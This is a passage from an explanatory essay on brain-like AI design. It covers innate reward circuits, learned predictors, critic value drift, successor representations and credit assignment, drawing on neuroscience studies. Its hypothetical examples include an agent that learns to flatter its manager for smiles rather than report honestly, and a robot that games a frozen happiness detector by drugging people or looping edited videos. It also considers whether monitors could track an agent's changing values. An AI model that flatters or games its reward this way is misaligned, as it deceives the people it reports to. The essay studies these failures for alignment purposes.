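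If the neurons were simply part of a fixed reward circuit, training with sugar pellets should not have changed what they were necessary for. But some groups had as few as four rats, and silencing neurons cannot show where the brain stores a memory. The rats may have stored the fear memory in the amygdala and only needed signals from the lateral hypothalamus to form it. *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior* (Petrovich, 2018) notes that earlier studies of learned food cues could not determine whether the region was responsible for motivation, learning or combining the two. Sharpe and colleagues provide better evidence that it contributes to learning, but their experiments don't show that the lasting changes are in the hypothalamus.

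### Special-purpose variables or general learning

Byrnes agrees that the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience but thinks that these changes differ from learning in the cortex. A rule such as "if you keep winning fights, become more aggressive" adjusts one quantity for a reason that can be stated in one sentence. A learning algorithm in Byrnes's sense produces something complicated and useful, and different experiences could have led it to any of an astronomically large number of other results. Byrnes knows of no such algorithm in the hypothalamus. The same chemistry could strengthen synapses in both cases, so finding long-term potentiation in the hypothalamus doesn't show that it has a learning algorithm.

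Someone who wants to freeze the innate part needs more than a fixed program controlling its changes, because a fixed program also trains the critic, and the critic isn't frozen. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus probably has many special-purpose rules, some of them complicated. An engineer could still accept these rules more easily than general learning, provided each one adjusts a setting with a known meaning and keeps it within limits.

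Aggression seems to meet this standard. Its trigger is specific, and its effect goes in one direction and levels off within a week. A designer could write down such a rule, cap it or leave it out.

Conditioned taste aversion is harder to classify. Someone who eats prawns and is sick that evening may find the taste disgusting for years. The rule is simple, but an animal that can tell 30 flavors apart and come to hate any of them could end up with any of 2³⁰ (about a billion) lists of hated flavors. By that count, taste aversion looks like learning. But each entry is easy to understand, since it connects one flavor with one reaction. Byrnes puts taste aversion in or near the gray area between the two kinds of change, and guesses that the brain stores the list in the brainstem or hypothalamus.

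If that guess is right, an engineer who froze those regions would also stop this learning. A rat treated this way would keep its old aversions but could not acquire one to a new poison. If the engineer instead let the list keep changing, the innate part would score the same prawns differently before and after an illness.

Sharpe and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with Byrnes's account. A rat could learn to fear any of a huge number of cues, so if the lateral hypothalamus stores such associations, it does what Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes could reply that the lateral hypothalamus only relays signals from other regions that learn. That would preserve the claim about where learning happens, but innate circuits would then take learned signals as input, so freezing the circuits would not freeze their output.

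### How a learned signal reaches an innate circuit

AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that are active when a mouse is short of food, provide fairly direct evidence of such inputs. They become quiet when a hungry animal detects food, before it has eaten any. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a 2025 review, reports that a cue that predicts food also quiets them, but only after the animal has learned what the cue means. The signal passes from the lateral hypothalamus through a neighboring area to the AgRP neurons, and the cells that send it respond more strongly to cues for higher-calorie food. Artificially silencing AgRP neurons can teach a mouse to prefer a flavor, so a learned cue that quiets them might also provide some reward before any food arrives, though this is an inference from separate experiments.

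Keramati and Gutkin's theory allows for something similar. Food is rewarding well before the body has digested it, so they suppose that the brain uses an estimate of what the food will do, based mainly on taste and smell. Replacing the true change K with the estimate K̂ gives

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

An older experiment supports this. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. Water delivered to the stomach relieved thirst just as well, but the animals couldn't taste or feel it, so they had nothing to base an estimate on.

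Keramati and Gutkin say that the brain's estimates of what a meal contains could come from evolution or from earlier learning. If they are learned, two meals with the same contents can bring different rewards to the same eater at the same level of hunger. For an eater at level 4 with a set point of 10, where reward is the reduction in distance from the set point, a meal that contains 3 units brings +3 if the brain estimates it at 3 and +5 if the brain estimates it at 5. On this theory, saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the brain overestimate what it contains.

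Byrnes proposes a more general mechanism in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Suppose a dog bites the newcomer on the way to the bakery. The mechanism would work roughly like this:

1. Pain activates an innate circuit in the Steering Subsystem, which makes the heart race.
2. A predictor in the Learning Subsystem receives signals about whatever the newcomer is perceiving and thinking. It adjusts its connections so that similar signals will make it predict the same reaction in future.
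3. The next day the newcomer sees the dog, or just thinks about it, and the predictor becomes active although nothing hurts.
4. The predictor's output goes to the Steering Subsystem. If the innate sensors are sending something decisive, such as pain, the innate circuit follows them. If they aren't, it may follow the predictor, and the newcomer's heart races again.
5. The reaction that results, whatever caused it, is what the predictor trains on next.

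Byrnes uses the term "defer-to-predictor mode" for when the innate circuit follows the predictor. This would explain how a debt can keep someone awake even though genes cannot encode the concept of debt. The genes would only have to build the alarm and a predictor connected to it, and the predictor would learn from experience what should trigger the alarm. But since such reactions can contribute to reward, the predictor would also help determine reward.

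### How an error can become permanent

The last step in that list can cause trouble. Let p be the strength of the reaction that the predictor expects and t the strength of the reaction that occurs. A simple learning rule is

change in p = α(t − p)

where α is the learning rate, say 0.1. Suppose that the prediction for dogs is 0.8 after the bite, and that the newcomer then meets only friendly dogs. If the innate sensors determine the reaction, t is 0 each time, and after ten dogs the prediction has fallen to about 0.28. But if the innate circuit follows the predictor, t equals p. The difference is zero, so the predictor learns nothing, and the prediction is still 0.8 after ten thousand friendly dogs.

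The psychiatrist Scott Alexander called this problem "trapped priors" in 2021. A prior is what someone believes or expects before seeing new evidence, and a trapped prior does not change in response to that evidence. Byrnes's example is a fear of spiders. A person with this fear may know that garden spiders are harmless, so their world model is correct. But no innate sensor detects harmlessness. If the mere idea of a spider causes strong arousal, the predictor may receive no signal that the arousal was a mistake.

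The equation describes an extreme case. Byrnes thinks the predictor may or may not improve with experience, and that even thousands of encounters might not be enough without carefully designed exposure therapy.

An engineer who checked only the innate rule in such an agent would find nothing wrong, because the rule would still treat real injuries correctly. The critic might be accurate too, since it predicts reward and meeting a spider really would bring a penalty. Freezing the innate circuit would not correct the mistake in the predictor.

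### Caring about someone who isn't there

Byrnes thinks a related arrangement helps explain compassion. The innate part would be a crude person-detector in the brainstem that responds to faces, voices, certain kinds of touch and a few other cues. A learned predictor would train on the detector's output and learn to respond to many other signs of a person, such as a name, a letter or the idea of somebody suffering.

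Suppose the baker goes abroad for a month, and the newcomer could take money from the shop without anyone finding out. The newcomer can't see or hear the baker, so the innate detector doesn't fire. If the predictor kept learning during that month, every thought of the baker would count as evidence that no person was involved. The newcomer's sympathy for absent people would fade as quickly as the fear of dogs in the first calculation, and the newcomer would find it easy to cheat them.

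Byrnes's proposal is that the predictor learns only when the innate cues show that a person is physically present. In terms of the earlier rule,

change in p = gα(t − p)

where g is 1 if a person is there and 0 otherwise. The predictor still works when g is 0. The newcomer can therefore imagine the baker coming home to an empty till, and feel bad about it, without the feeling wearing off through repetition.

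Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering someone a small bubble tea for their spouse if they press a button that vaporizes a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, and the aliens are too far away for any human to meet. Byrnes would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, even if the aliens have no faces.

This is a hypothesis. Byrnes arrived at it by asking what sort of circuit could produce ordinary social feelings, and he calls the version given here oversimplified.

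A commenter on the essay argued that for most of history people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer every day, yet very few objected. If a person's physical presence teaches compassion, those people should have learned it. The commenter thinks that much more of morality comes from culture, which people learn through their world models and only later come to feel strongly about.

Byrnes offers a possible answer in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). The detector can miss people as well as mistake things for them, and people often shut out someone else's suffering because noticing it feels worse. Culture affects detection too. Some people regard bees as little machines but start to care about them once their friends do. This makes the theory compatible with the history of slavery but also harder to test. Under the theory, two people with the same innate social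 rule can also get very different rewards from the same scene, depending on what they have learned to count as someone who matters.

In the same essay, Byrnes corrects his earlier association of paused learning with kindness. He now thinks that pausing by itself tends to produce phobias and risk aversion. In the aliens example, kindness depends on the reward being about the right thing, namely whether the person believes the aliens are happy. A gate on learning can preserve a kind reaction once it exists, but it would preserve a groundless fear just as well.

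Someone who built predictors like these into an AI would have to decide whether the predictors should ever stop learning. Byrnes is uncomfortable with both choices. If they keep learning, the agent will eventually reach situations, perhaps through new technology, where their training signals no longer match what the designers intended. If they stop, the agent's ideas will keep changing, and the predictors' old reactions will no longer mean what they did. Byrnes leans towards letting them keep learning, as they do in people. The innate rule could then be frozen for the agent's whole life while some of the rule's inputs kept changing.

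### An unchangeable cost with changing inputs

LeCun's design, with its immutable intrinsic cost, has a similar problem. When Byrnes criticized the design, a commenter pointed out that the cost module seems to receive latent variables, the internal summaries that the perception system and the world model learn to produce, rather than raw camera images. Byrnes had trouble seeing how this could work, because the summaries would keep changing as the agent learned, while the module that used them was supposed to stay the same.

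Suppose the cost is twice the value of latent variable 17, and that this variable is at 0.9 when the battery is nearly empty, giving a cost of 1.8. Further learning might move the information about the battery to variable 18 and leave variable 17 at 0.1. The new encoding could be just as accurate as the old one, and a world model that had learned along with it would predict equally well. But the cost module, though immutable in the sense that nobody has edited it, would now assign a nearly empty battery a cost of only 0.2, and the agent might stop recharging.

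One alternative is to connect the cost module directly to the sensors. Byrnes describes how engineers might do this for a cost meant to make a robot kind. They would record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to label it, for example by whether the humans in view look happy. They would then train a network to predict the labels from the images, freeze the network and put it in the cost module. After that, nothing the robot learned could change the score of a particular image.

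But that score would depend only on appearances. Byrnes imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin so that they keep thanking it. It might also discover that videos of happy people score well, edit them until some odd texture produces an extreme score, and watch the result on a loop. Both behaviors would be specification gaming. Such a module would also miss anything out of view, so the baker's distress abroad would not affect it.

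Latent variables could in principle represent that distress, along with debts, promises and everything else the agent understands. Using them would let the designer reward or penalize many more things, but the same situation might not always get the same score.

A compromise would be to give the cost module its own frozen copy of the perception system while the rest of the agent keeps learning with a second copy. The brain similarly has a separate, mostly hardwired visual system in the superior colliculus. The cost module would still score familiar scenes the same way, but the frozen copy could represent later inventions only with features it learned before the freeze.

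Even the raw signals from a camera depend on the hardware. With a wider lens, the same pixel would show a different part of the room. The superior colliculus seems to handle similar problems by adjusting how it aims the eyes and aligns the senses. Byrnes thinks this may be another case of real learning in the brainstem. A completely frozen module could not adjust itself, so engineers would have to recalibrate it whenever they changed the camera.

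## Why the critic's estimates change under a fixed reward function

Suppose engineers avoid the problem of changing inputs by wiring a frozen detector for smiling faces straight to the camera, so the same image always brings the same reward. The critic's estimates will still change, because the value of a situation also depends on what is likely to happen next.

### The value equation

Reinforcement learning researchers usually define value with this equation:

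V = R + γPV

V lists the total future reward the agent can expect from each state, or situation it can be in. R lists the immediate reward of each state. P is a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the agent will go from s to s′ in the next step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. So the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow it.

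V is on both sides, but a little algebra isolates it. Subtracting γPV gives (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The solution is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where the −1 marks the inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by I − γP. *Reward Bases* gives the same result as a sum:

V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

The first term is the reward now, the second is the expected reward one step ahead, and so on.

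The innate reward function fixes R. It does not fix P, which combines how the world responds to each action with how often the agent chooses that action:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s′|s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. V can therefore change when the world changes or when the agent starts behaving differently, even if R stays the same. The critic's estimate of V can also change because the agent doesn't know the true probabilities and may find out that it had them wrong.

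### An honest report and a flattering one

Suppose the agent writes reports for a manager, and the detector gives a reward of 1 when the manager smiles. For simplicity, the smile comes one step after the report, the discount factor is 0.9, and no later rewards count. An honest report earns a smile with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The agent thinks flattery works only half the time, so it values flattery at 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 and writes honest reports instead.

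Then the agent learns that flattery works with probability 0.98. The value of flattery rises to 0.882, and the ranking reverses. The detector has not changed and still gives a reward of 1 for a smile.

The value of a situation also depends on the agent's own behavior. Under the old probabilities, the moment before the agent chooses which report to write is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.567 if it picks honesty and flattery equally often, and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 if it always picks honesty. The manager is the same in both cases, but being asked for a report is worth more in the second because the agent responds better.

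The new ranking of the two reports correctly predicts smiles. It is bad only for the designers, who wanted honest reports but rewarded smiles. This is specification gaming, and it happened because the critic learned to predict reward accurately. If the manager got tired of flattery and smiled at it only a third of the time, the same learning would lower flattery's value to 0.30, and the honest report would rank higher again. Freezing the critic before the agent discovered how well flattery works would preserve the honest ranking, but freezing it afterwards would keep the agent flattering the manager even after the manager came to hate it.

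### How a critic learns from its errors

A critic can learn these values without ever writing down the table P. In temporal-difference learning, it compares its estimate for one state with what it finds one step later:

δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The prediction error δ is positive if things turned out better than the critic expected and negative if they turned out worse. As before, α is the learning rate.

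If α is 0.1 and the critic's estimate for flattery is 0.45, a smile gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = 0.45, and the estimate rises to 0.495. If the manager doesn't smile, δ is −0.45 and the estimate falls to 0.405. If the manager smiles 98% of the time, the estimate rises towards 0.882. On average, it passes 0.81, the value of an honest report, after 18 flattering reports.

The update uses V(s′), which is itself an estimate. This lets value spread backwards from a reward to the events that lead up to it, which is how the bakery sign came to have a high value before the newcomer had tasted anything that morning. Because the critic partly trains on its own estimates, an error about one state can also spread to the states before it.

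Many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries something like δ in the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning that a signal came before a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice, and if no juice came, their activity dropped at the time it was due. The prediction error is likewise positive when a reward is unexpected, near zero when it is expected, and negative when an expected reward doesn't come. On this account, dopamine changes the learned values by training the critic, while the innate circuits determine what counts as reward. The account is probably incomplete, because dopamine also seems to affect choices that look planned.

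### Storing predictions and rewards apart

Temporal-difference learning as described so far combines facts and rewards in a single number. An engineer can't tell from the value 0.45 whether flattery usually fails or smiles are worth little. It would help if the agent stored facts and rewards separately.

Peter Dayan proposed a way to do this in 1993, called the successor representation. It gives a name to the matrix in the value equation:

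M = (I − γP)⁻¹, so V = MR

Each entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after the agent starts in s, with later visits discounted. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that M depends on the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions. The agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning, using errors in predicting which states it will visit instead of errors in predicting reward. It learns the reward of each state separately and multiplies M by these rewards when it has to choose.

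In the smile example, the entry that links flattery to a smile is originally 0.45. If the designers doubled the reward for a smile, the agent could learn the new reward and immediately value flattery at 0.9. But if the manager became easier to flatter, 0.45 would be the wrong prediction, and the agent would have to revise M. This can be slow when the change is several steps away, because M stores totals over whole journeys, and the entries for an early state stay out of date until the agent has traveled from that state again. A planner that stored only single steps could use the new step at once, but it would have to do much more calculation. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes this as a drawback of storing answers in advance, since the agent can then answer only certain questions accurately.

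Freezing R in the successor representation would not fix the agent's values, because they also depend on M, the agent's learned predictions of which states will follow. The value of flattery rose from 0.45 to 0.882 through a change in M alone. Freezing only R would still pass the second of the three tests, because the agent could go on learning where its actions lead.

A less obvious problem is that M reflects the agent's past preferences as well as facts about the world. M contains P, and P depends on what the agent tends to do, which depends on what it has found rewarding. Suppose the newcomer almost never walks down a certain alley because there is nothing there. Their expected number of visits to the alley, starting from home, might be 0.01. If they hear that a shop in the alley now gives away something worth 10, the successor representation multiplies 10 by 0.01 and values the new opportunity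 at only 0.1, because the newcomer had no reason to go there before.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

Momennejad and colleagues tested in 2017 whether people use something like a successor representation. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games each. In a typical game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and learned which starting picture led to more. In a second phase, both sequences began at the middle picture, and the researchers had changed something:

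- In eight games they swapped the two final rewards.
- In eight games they swapped the routes, so that each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending.
- In four control games they changed nothing.

The participants then said which starting picture they preferred, although they had not seen either one since the first phase.

Swapping the rewards and swapping the routes each made the other starting picture the better choice. A person who had only stored a value for each starting picture would miss both changes. A person who planned one step at a time would adjust to both equally well. A person who relied only on a successor representation would adjust to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped routes.

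The participants adjusted to both changes, but they did better when the rewards changed than when the routes did (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also took longer to answer after the routes changed. No single method predicts this pattern. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine a successor representation with some step-by-step planning.

In a second experiment, 88 people guided a character through the rooms of a castle after learning which first move led to the most treasure. The odds that they switched to a better first move were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary change in rewards as after a change in which moves were possible. To check whether people simply find rewards easier to learn about than routes, the researchers added a condition in which a large reward appeared in a room that people had previously had little reason to enter. These participants only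 had to learn about a reward, but their odds of switching were about half as high as after the ordinary change. This suggests that the difficulty came from their stored predictions about where they would go.

A much larger study complicates this result. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people in an environment with ten states. Half were high-risk drinkers, and the task took place in either a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. The closest comparison with the 2017 experiments is the group of 130 low-risk drinkers who looked for cash in the apartment. They, too, adjusted far better to changed rewards than to changed routes. After a change of routes, they switched barely more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake. Unlike the 2017 participants, they adjusted to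 a new reward in a neglected place as well as they did to an ordinary change in rewards.

Musial and colleagues consider two main explanations. People may plan step by step but learn rewards faster than routes, an explanation the castle experiment had seemed to exclude. Or they may use a successor representation that assumes random choices instead of their usual ones. They could have formed it at the start of each environment, when the task made them take every path once. The second explanation fits the data somewhat better, but the study can't rule out the first.

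The second explanation would make it easier to separate facts from values. Predictions that assume random choices don't include the agent's preferences, so the alley would not get a low number just because the newcomer had ignored it. The predictions would still be slow to reflect a change of routes, and people may not use this method everywhere. In the virtual bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to use it less and rely more on simple stored values, which mix facts and rewards completely.

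A designer can give an agent a full step-by-step model instead of a successor representation. But the human results suggest that a system under pressure to decide quickly may store predictions in a form that already reflects its past choices, and a brain-like agent would be under the same pressure.

### Facts that change decisions

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes separates facts from values differently, using two learning algorithms that run all the time. One learns how the world works and finds plans. The other, which is temporal-difference learning or something like it, updates desires from the reward function. If someone enjoys a new activity, the second algorithm gives them a desire to do it again. If they are told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, only the first algorithm updates, so their desires don't change. Such a fact can still affect their decisions,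 just as the bakery's Monday closing changes the newcomer's route.

This seems to conflict with the smile example, where learning a fact nearly doubled the value of flattery, mostly because "value" is used in two senses. V in the equation is the value of being in a state or following a plan, so it already includes the facts about where the plan leads. Byrnes's desires are closer to the value that a concept has in itself. Suppose a colleague tells the agent that flattery nearly always works on this manager. In Byrnes's weighted sum, the thought of flattering the manager now contains a much more confident expectation of a smile. The value of the concept "smile" has not changed, and "flattery" need not have any value of its own yet. The agent still wants a smile, and it writes a flattering report because it has learned a better way to get one.

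The separation between knowledge and desire weakens once the agent acts on what it knows. Learning that flattering reports earn smiles does not itself change the agent's desires, but it leads the agent to give more such reports. The second algorithm learns from each one that earns a smile, and after a few dozen, flattery may have a high stored value of its own, so that the agent wants to flatter for its own sake and not only for the smiles.

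Anyone monitoring such an agent would therefore have to decide which kind of value to watch. An alarm on the values of plans would go off whenever the agent learned something useful, while an alarm on the values of concepts would go off only after the agent had been flattering people for some time.

Either alarm requires a way to tell the agent's beliefs from its desires. Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to keep them in two separate but connected structures, both learned and both hard to read. According to Byrnes, Wentworth expects a single larger structure that contains beliefs and desires implicitly. If Wentworth is right, the agent's desires might not be a separate part that anyone could monitor or freeze.

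### Changes that no new fact explains

The changes described so far happen because the world is different, the agent behaves differently, or it has learned something. The estimates of critics built from neural networks also change when none of these things has happened.

A critic with a separate entry for every state could update one and leave the others alone. But a brain-like agent would hardly ever be in exactly the same situation twice, so it would need to apply what it learned in one situation to others. Neural networks do this by using the same connections for many states, and the drawback is that an update for one state can shift the estimates for the rest. Researchers call this churn. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define it as the change in a network's outputs for inputs that were not in the batch of data it just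 trained on. A simplified version of their formula is

change in V(s̄) ≈ α · k(s̄, s) · δ(s)

where s is the state that the agent is learning about, s̄ is some other state, and k measures how strongly the network ties the two together.

Suppose the agent, which now values flattery at 0.882 and honesty at 0.81, tells a visitor a joke. It was sure of a smile, so it valued the joke at 0.9, but the visitor doesn't smile and δ is −0.9. If k between jokes and flattery is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the value of flattery falls by about 0.081, to 0.801. If the network doesn't connect jokes with honest reports, honesty stays at 0.81 and again ranks above flattery, even though the agent has learned nothing about reports.

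This change in the agent's ranking is a sensible generalization if people who dislike jokes also tend to dislike flattery, but it is unjustified if the two are unrelated. The critic's update is the same in both cases, so an engineer would need to know the relevant facts about the world, as well as inspect the critic, to tell justified changes from unjustified ones.

The critic's estimates can shift often. Tang and Berseth cite a 2022 finding by Schaul and colleagues that a single ordinary update to a common type of game-playing agent changed its highest-rated action in about 10% of the situations in its memory. Tang and Berseth argue that these shifts can compound, because a shift in the critic's estimates changes which actions look best, and the changed actions affect the next updates, which cause more shifts. They take a second batch of data during training and penalize the network for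 changing its outputs on that batch. This reduced the shifts and improved the agents' performance.

Small differences in value are easily lost to errors in the critic's estimates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that errors which average out to zero can still change what an agent does. The agent picks a worse action whenever the errors favor that action by more than the gap in value between it and the best one. The gap between flattery and honesty is 0.072. If the critic rated the better of the two 0.04 too low and the other 0.04 too high, the combined error of 0.08 would flip the ranking.

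Chen and colleagues also describe an error that does not average out. Suppose an action earns a reward and leads to a very similar state. Raising the estimate for that action in the first state also raises it in the second, because the network treats them alike. The agent then expects to repeat the action in the second state, and this expectation raises the estimate in the first state again. If the network keeps replaying the same experience, the estimate approaches

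r/(1 − γ)

For a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 10, which would be right if the agent got the reward at every step forever, but it may have got it only once. Although the inflation has a limit and the formula describes an idealized case, Chen and colleagues found signs of the loop when they trained an agent on the Atari game *Alien*. In the next state, the critic preferred the action the agent had just taken far more often than one would expect with 18 possible actions.

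*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) notes that earlier work saw churn as a useful, hidden form of exploration, since an agent whose preferences keep shifting will try more things. That might help an agent early in its training, but it is less desirable in one that has been running a company's accounts for three years.

Long training may make churn worse. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learned one task after another. Such agents often lose plasticity, meaning they gradually get worse at learning anything new. Tang and colleagues found that churn increased at the same time. They attribute this to the network responding to different situations in increasingly similar ways, so that each update also changes more of the other estimates. Reducing churn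 improved learning across 24 environments and beat related methods in most of them.

This result bears on brain-like agents, which would also learn for a long time, but the experiment doesn't isolate drift under a fixed reward function. The tasks differed in their rewards or in how the environment worked, so some of the agents' old estimates needed to change. It is still encouraging that reducing churn helped them learn, because this suggests that a designer can remove some of the unjustified change without making the agent less able to learn.

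*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, a 2026 paper, keeps part of the network fixed to limit how far its outputs can move. Each layer combines a pathway that never changes with one that learns, and the network learns how much to use each. The resulting agents performed about as well as those trained with the best existing methods. The fixed pathway doesn't store any particular value, so it makes estimates steadier without determining what the agent ends up wanting.

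Even without a long series of tasks, a reward function may leave much of an agent's behavior undecided. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers train the same algorithm several times on the same task with the same reward. Random differences, such as in the starting weights or the order of the data, can lead to agents that behave quite differently even when they score about the same. The researchers made the agents choose more randomly wherever two critics, trained side by side, disagreed. Over 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the differences in behavior between runs by up to a factor of about a hundred and kept performance competitive, although the agents needed somewhat more training data. These were differences between separate agents, and a single agent's behavior might not change as much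 during its life. But an engineer who copied a frozen reward function into a second agent could not assume that the two would behave alike.

### How steady value signals are in the brain

A few recordings suggest that at least some of the brain's value signals are fairly stable, even though brains also store many memories in overlapping sets of connections, which might be expected to cause severe churn. In 2023 David Ottenheimer and colleagues published a study of mice that had learned how likely each of several odors was to bring a reward. They followed individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex over several days and found that the neurons' responses to the odors were largely preserved. The odors kept their meanings throughout, so there was no reason for the critic's estimates to change.

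Hyoung Kim and Okihide Hikosaka found in 2013 that monkeys keep lasting and changeable values in different parts of the caudate nucleus, a region of the striatum. Neurons at its front end, the head, tracked the values of objects whose rewards kept switching, while neurons in the tail responded to objects that had been reliably good or bad over long training. When the researchers temporarily shut down the head, the monkeys had trouble telling good objects from bad ones only if the values had been switching, and when they shut down the tail, only if the values were long established.

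Neither study shows that an animal's values as a whole stay the same. A neuron can respond to an odor in the same way for a week while the cells that receive its signal change how they respond to it. Stable responses over a few days of an unchanging task are also weak evidence of stability over a lifetime in a changing world. But the monkey experiment suggests that a critic can have separate stores of value that learn at different speeds. If an engineer built an agent this way and froze only the slow store, the old values would remain, but the fast store could still reverse the agent's choices whenever rewards began to switch.

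## How learned concepts become preferences

The monkeys in that experiment learned values for objects they could see. People also want to pay off a debt, visit Paris or keep a bakery open, and no innate circuit can recognize any of these. Byrnes argues that people want things they pick out using concepts from their world model, and that a concept gains value when an innate reward arrives while the person is thinking about it.

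### Wanting requires a concept

A person can't yet like a pattern of sounds they have never conceived of, or plan to hear it, even if they would find it delightful. One of Byrnes's readers objected that someone who loves the affection of two kinds of cat would also love that of a third, similar kind, so in a sense they already like it. Byrnes would say only that they would like it if the thought of it occurred to them. Similarly, most people would say they didn't find their boyfriend cute a year before they knew he existed.

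This is partly a dispute about the word "like", but it matters for planning. An innate reward function can score an experience the first time it happens, but a planner can pursue only what the world model already represents. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore want different things because one has encountered something the other has not.

Having the concept may not be enough either, because an agent can correctly predict that something would be highly rewarding and still not want it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, imagining it hardly moves him. People get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it, so the critic seems to learn much more from direct experience than from hearsay.

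Because preferences attach to concepts, the same object can also be more or less attractive depending on how someone thinks about it. Byrnes imagines a choice of prizes between five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, and five OK plates. Some people would probably take the fifteen plates over the five lovely ones because they get more, and the five lovely plates over the OK ones because they are nicer. But they might also take the OK plates over the fifteen, because the mixed set looks worse on average. Nobody has run this exact experiment, though similar ones exist. If Byrnes is right, these preferences go in a circle because the comparisons bring different concepts to mind, either "more plates" or "nicer plates". He expects brain-like agents to have circular preferences too, and to straighten out the ones they notice, which would change what they want without changing their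 rewards.

### A slice of cake

Byrnes's main example of credit assignment is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake covered in marzipan. When he takes a bite, receptors in his mouth detect sugar and fat, and innate circuits score the bite as good. At the same time, his cortex is producing a thought like "I am eating prinsesstårta". The concept gets credit for the taste as learned predictors, like the one that made the newcomer's heart race at the thought of the dog, adjust to predict a sweet taste and reward when he has that thought again.

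Two years later it occurs to him that he could go and buy some cake. The thought includes his learned concept of cake, so the predictors forecast sweetness and reward even though he isn't eating. The innate circuits respond to the forecast by favoring the thought, which holds his attention long enough to become a plan, while less rewarding ideas drop away. He may end up crossing town to buy a cake, although no gene encodes the concept of cake.

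The innate circuits can also change their response to such a forecast. If Byrnes feels sick, planning to eat the cake becomes unpleasant, and even the abstract idea of cake becomes slightly unpleasant, although he has not eaten any bad cake.

### Which thought gets the credit

As a first approximation, Byrnes's rule is "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." A rule this simple will sometimes credit the wrong thought. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes going on a date, feeling butterflies in her stomach and concluding that she had found true love. Later that evening she realized she was coming down with the flu.

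The thought that is active "right now", when pain arrives, may have nothing to do with the pain's cause. Suppose someone punches Byrnes in the back while he is thinking about a television show he watched last night. His brain has to register the punch before it assigns credit for the pain, or he would flinch whenever he remembered the show. Byrnes thinks it mostly does, though a little of the credit may still go to the show.

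To learn from food poisoning, the brain has to link nausea to food eaten hours earlier. The brother of one of Byrnes's readers liked mushrooms, but came to hate them after he ate some at a restaurant and got carsick on a mountain road later that day. Adaikkan and Rosenblum described a possible mechanism in 2015. Neurons in the taste cortex enter a special chemical state after they fire and stay in it for several hours. When nausea comes, the brain could assign credit to the neurons in that state instead of to the current thought.

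A second qualification is that some concepts are eligible for some kinds of credit and not for others, which fits the brother's blaming the mushrooms and not the car. John Garcia and Robert Koelling demonstrated this in 1966. They let thirsty rats drink flavored water from a spout that flashed and clicked at each lick. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxic salt, and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the flavor separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavor but drank readily from the flashing, clicking spout, while the rats that had been shocked avoided the spout but drank the flavored water readily.

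Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea gets input from the taste cortex but not from areas that handle sight and sound, so it could not learn to associate a click with nausea even if the click were the cause. The 1966 experiment shows the bias but doesn't establish that this wiring produces it. Adult rats might also have learned from experience that food makes them ill and noises don't. But in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar bias in one-day-old rats, using texture in place of light and noise, which makes an innate origin more likely. Such a bias is separate from the reward function because it affects which concept gains or loses value, not how bad nausea is.

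Byrnes's third qualification is that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit. Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking, published in the late 1960s, are the classic evidence. Kamin's rats pressed a lever for food. In one group, a noise came before a shock 16 times, and then the noise and a light came together before the same shock eight times. A comparison group had only the eight trials with both. Kamin then turned on the light alone and measured how much the rats slowed their pressing, on a scale where 0.5 means no fear and 0 means they stopped completely. The comparison group scored 0.05. The rats that already knew about the noise scored 0.45, so they had learned almost nothing about the light, although it had come before the shock just as often.

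Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a simpler relative of the temporal-difference rule. Every cue that is present changes by the same amount:

change in vᵢ = α(r − (v₁ + v₂ + …))

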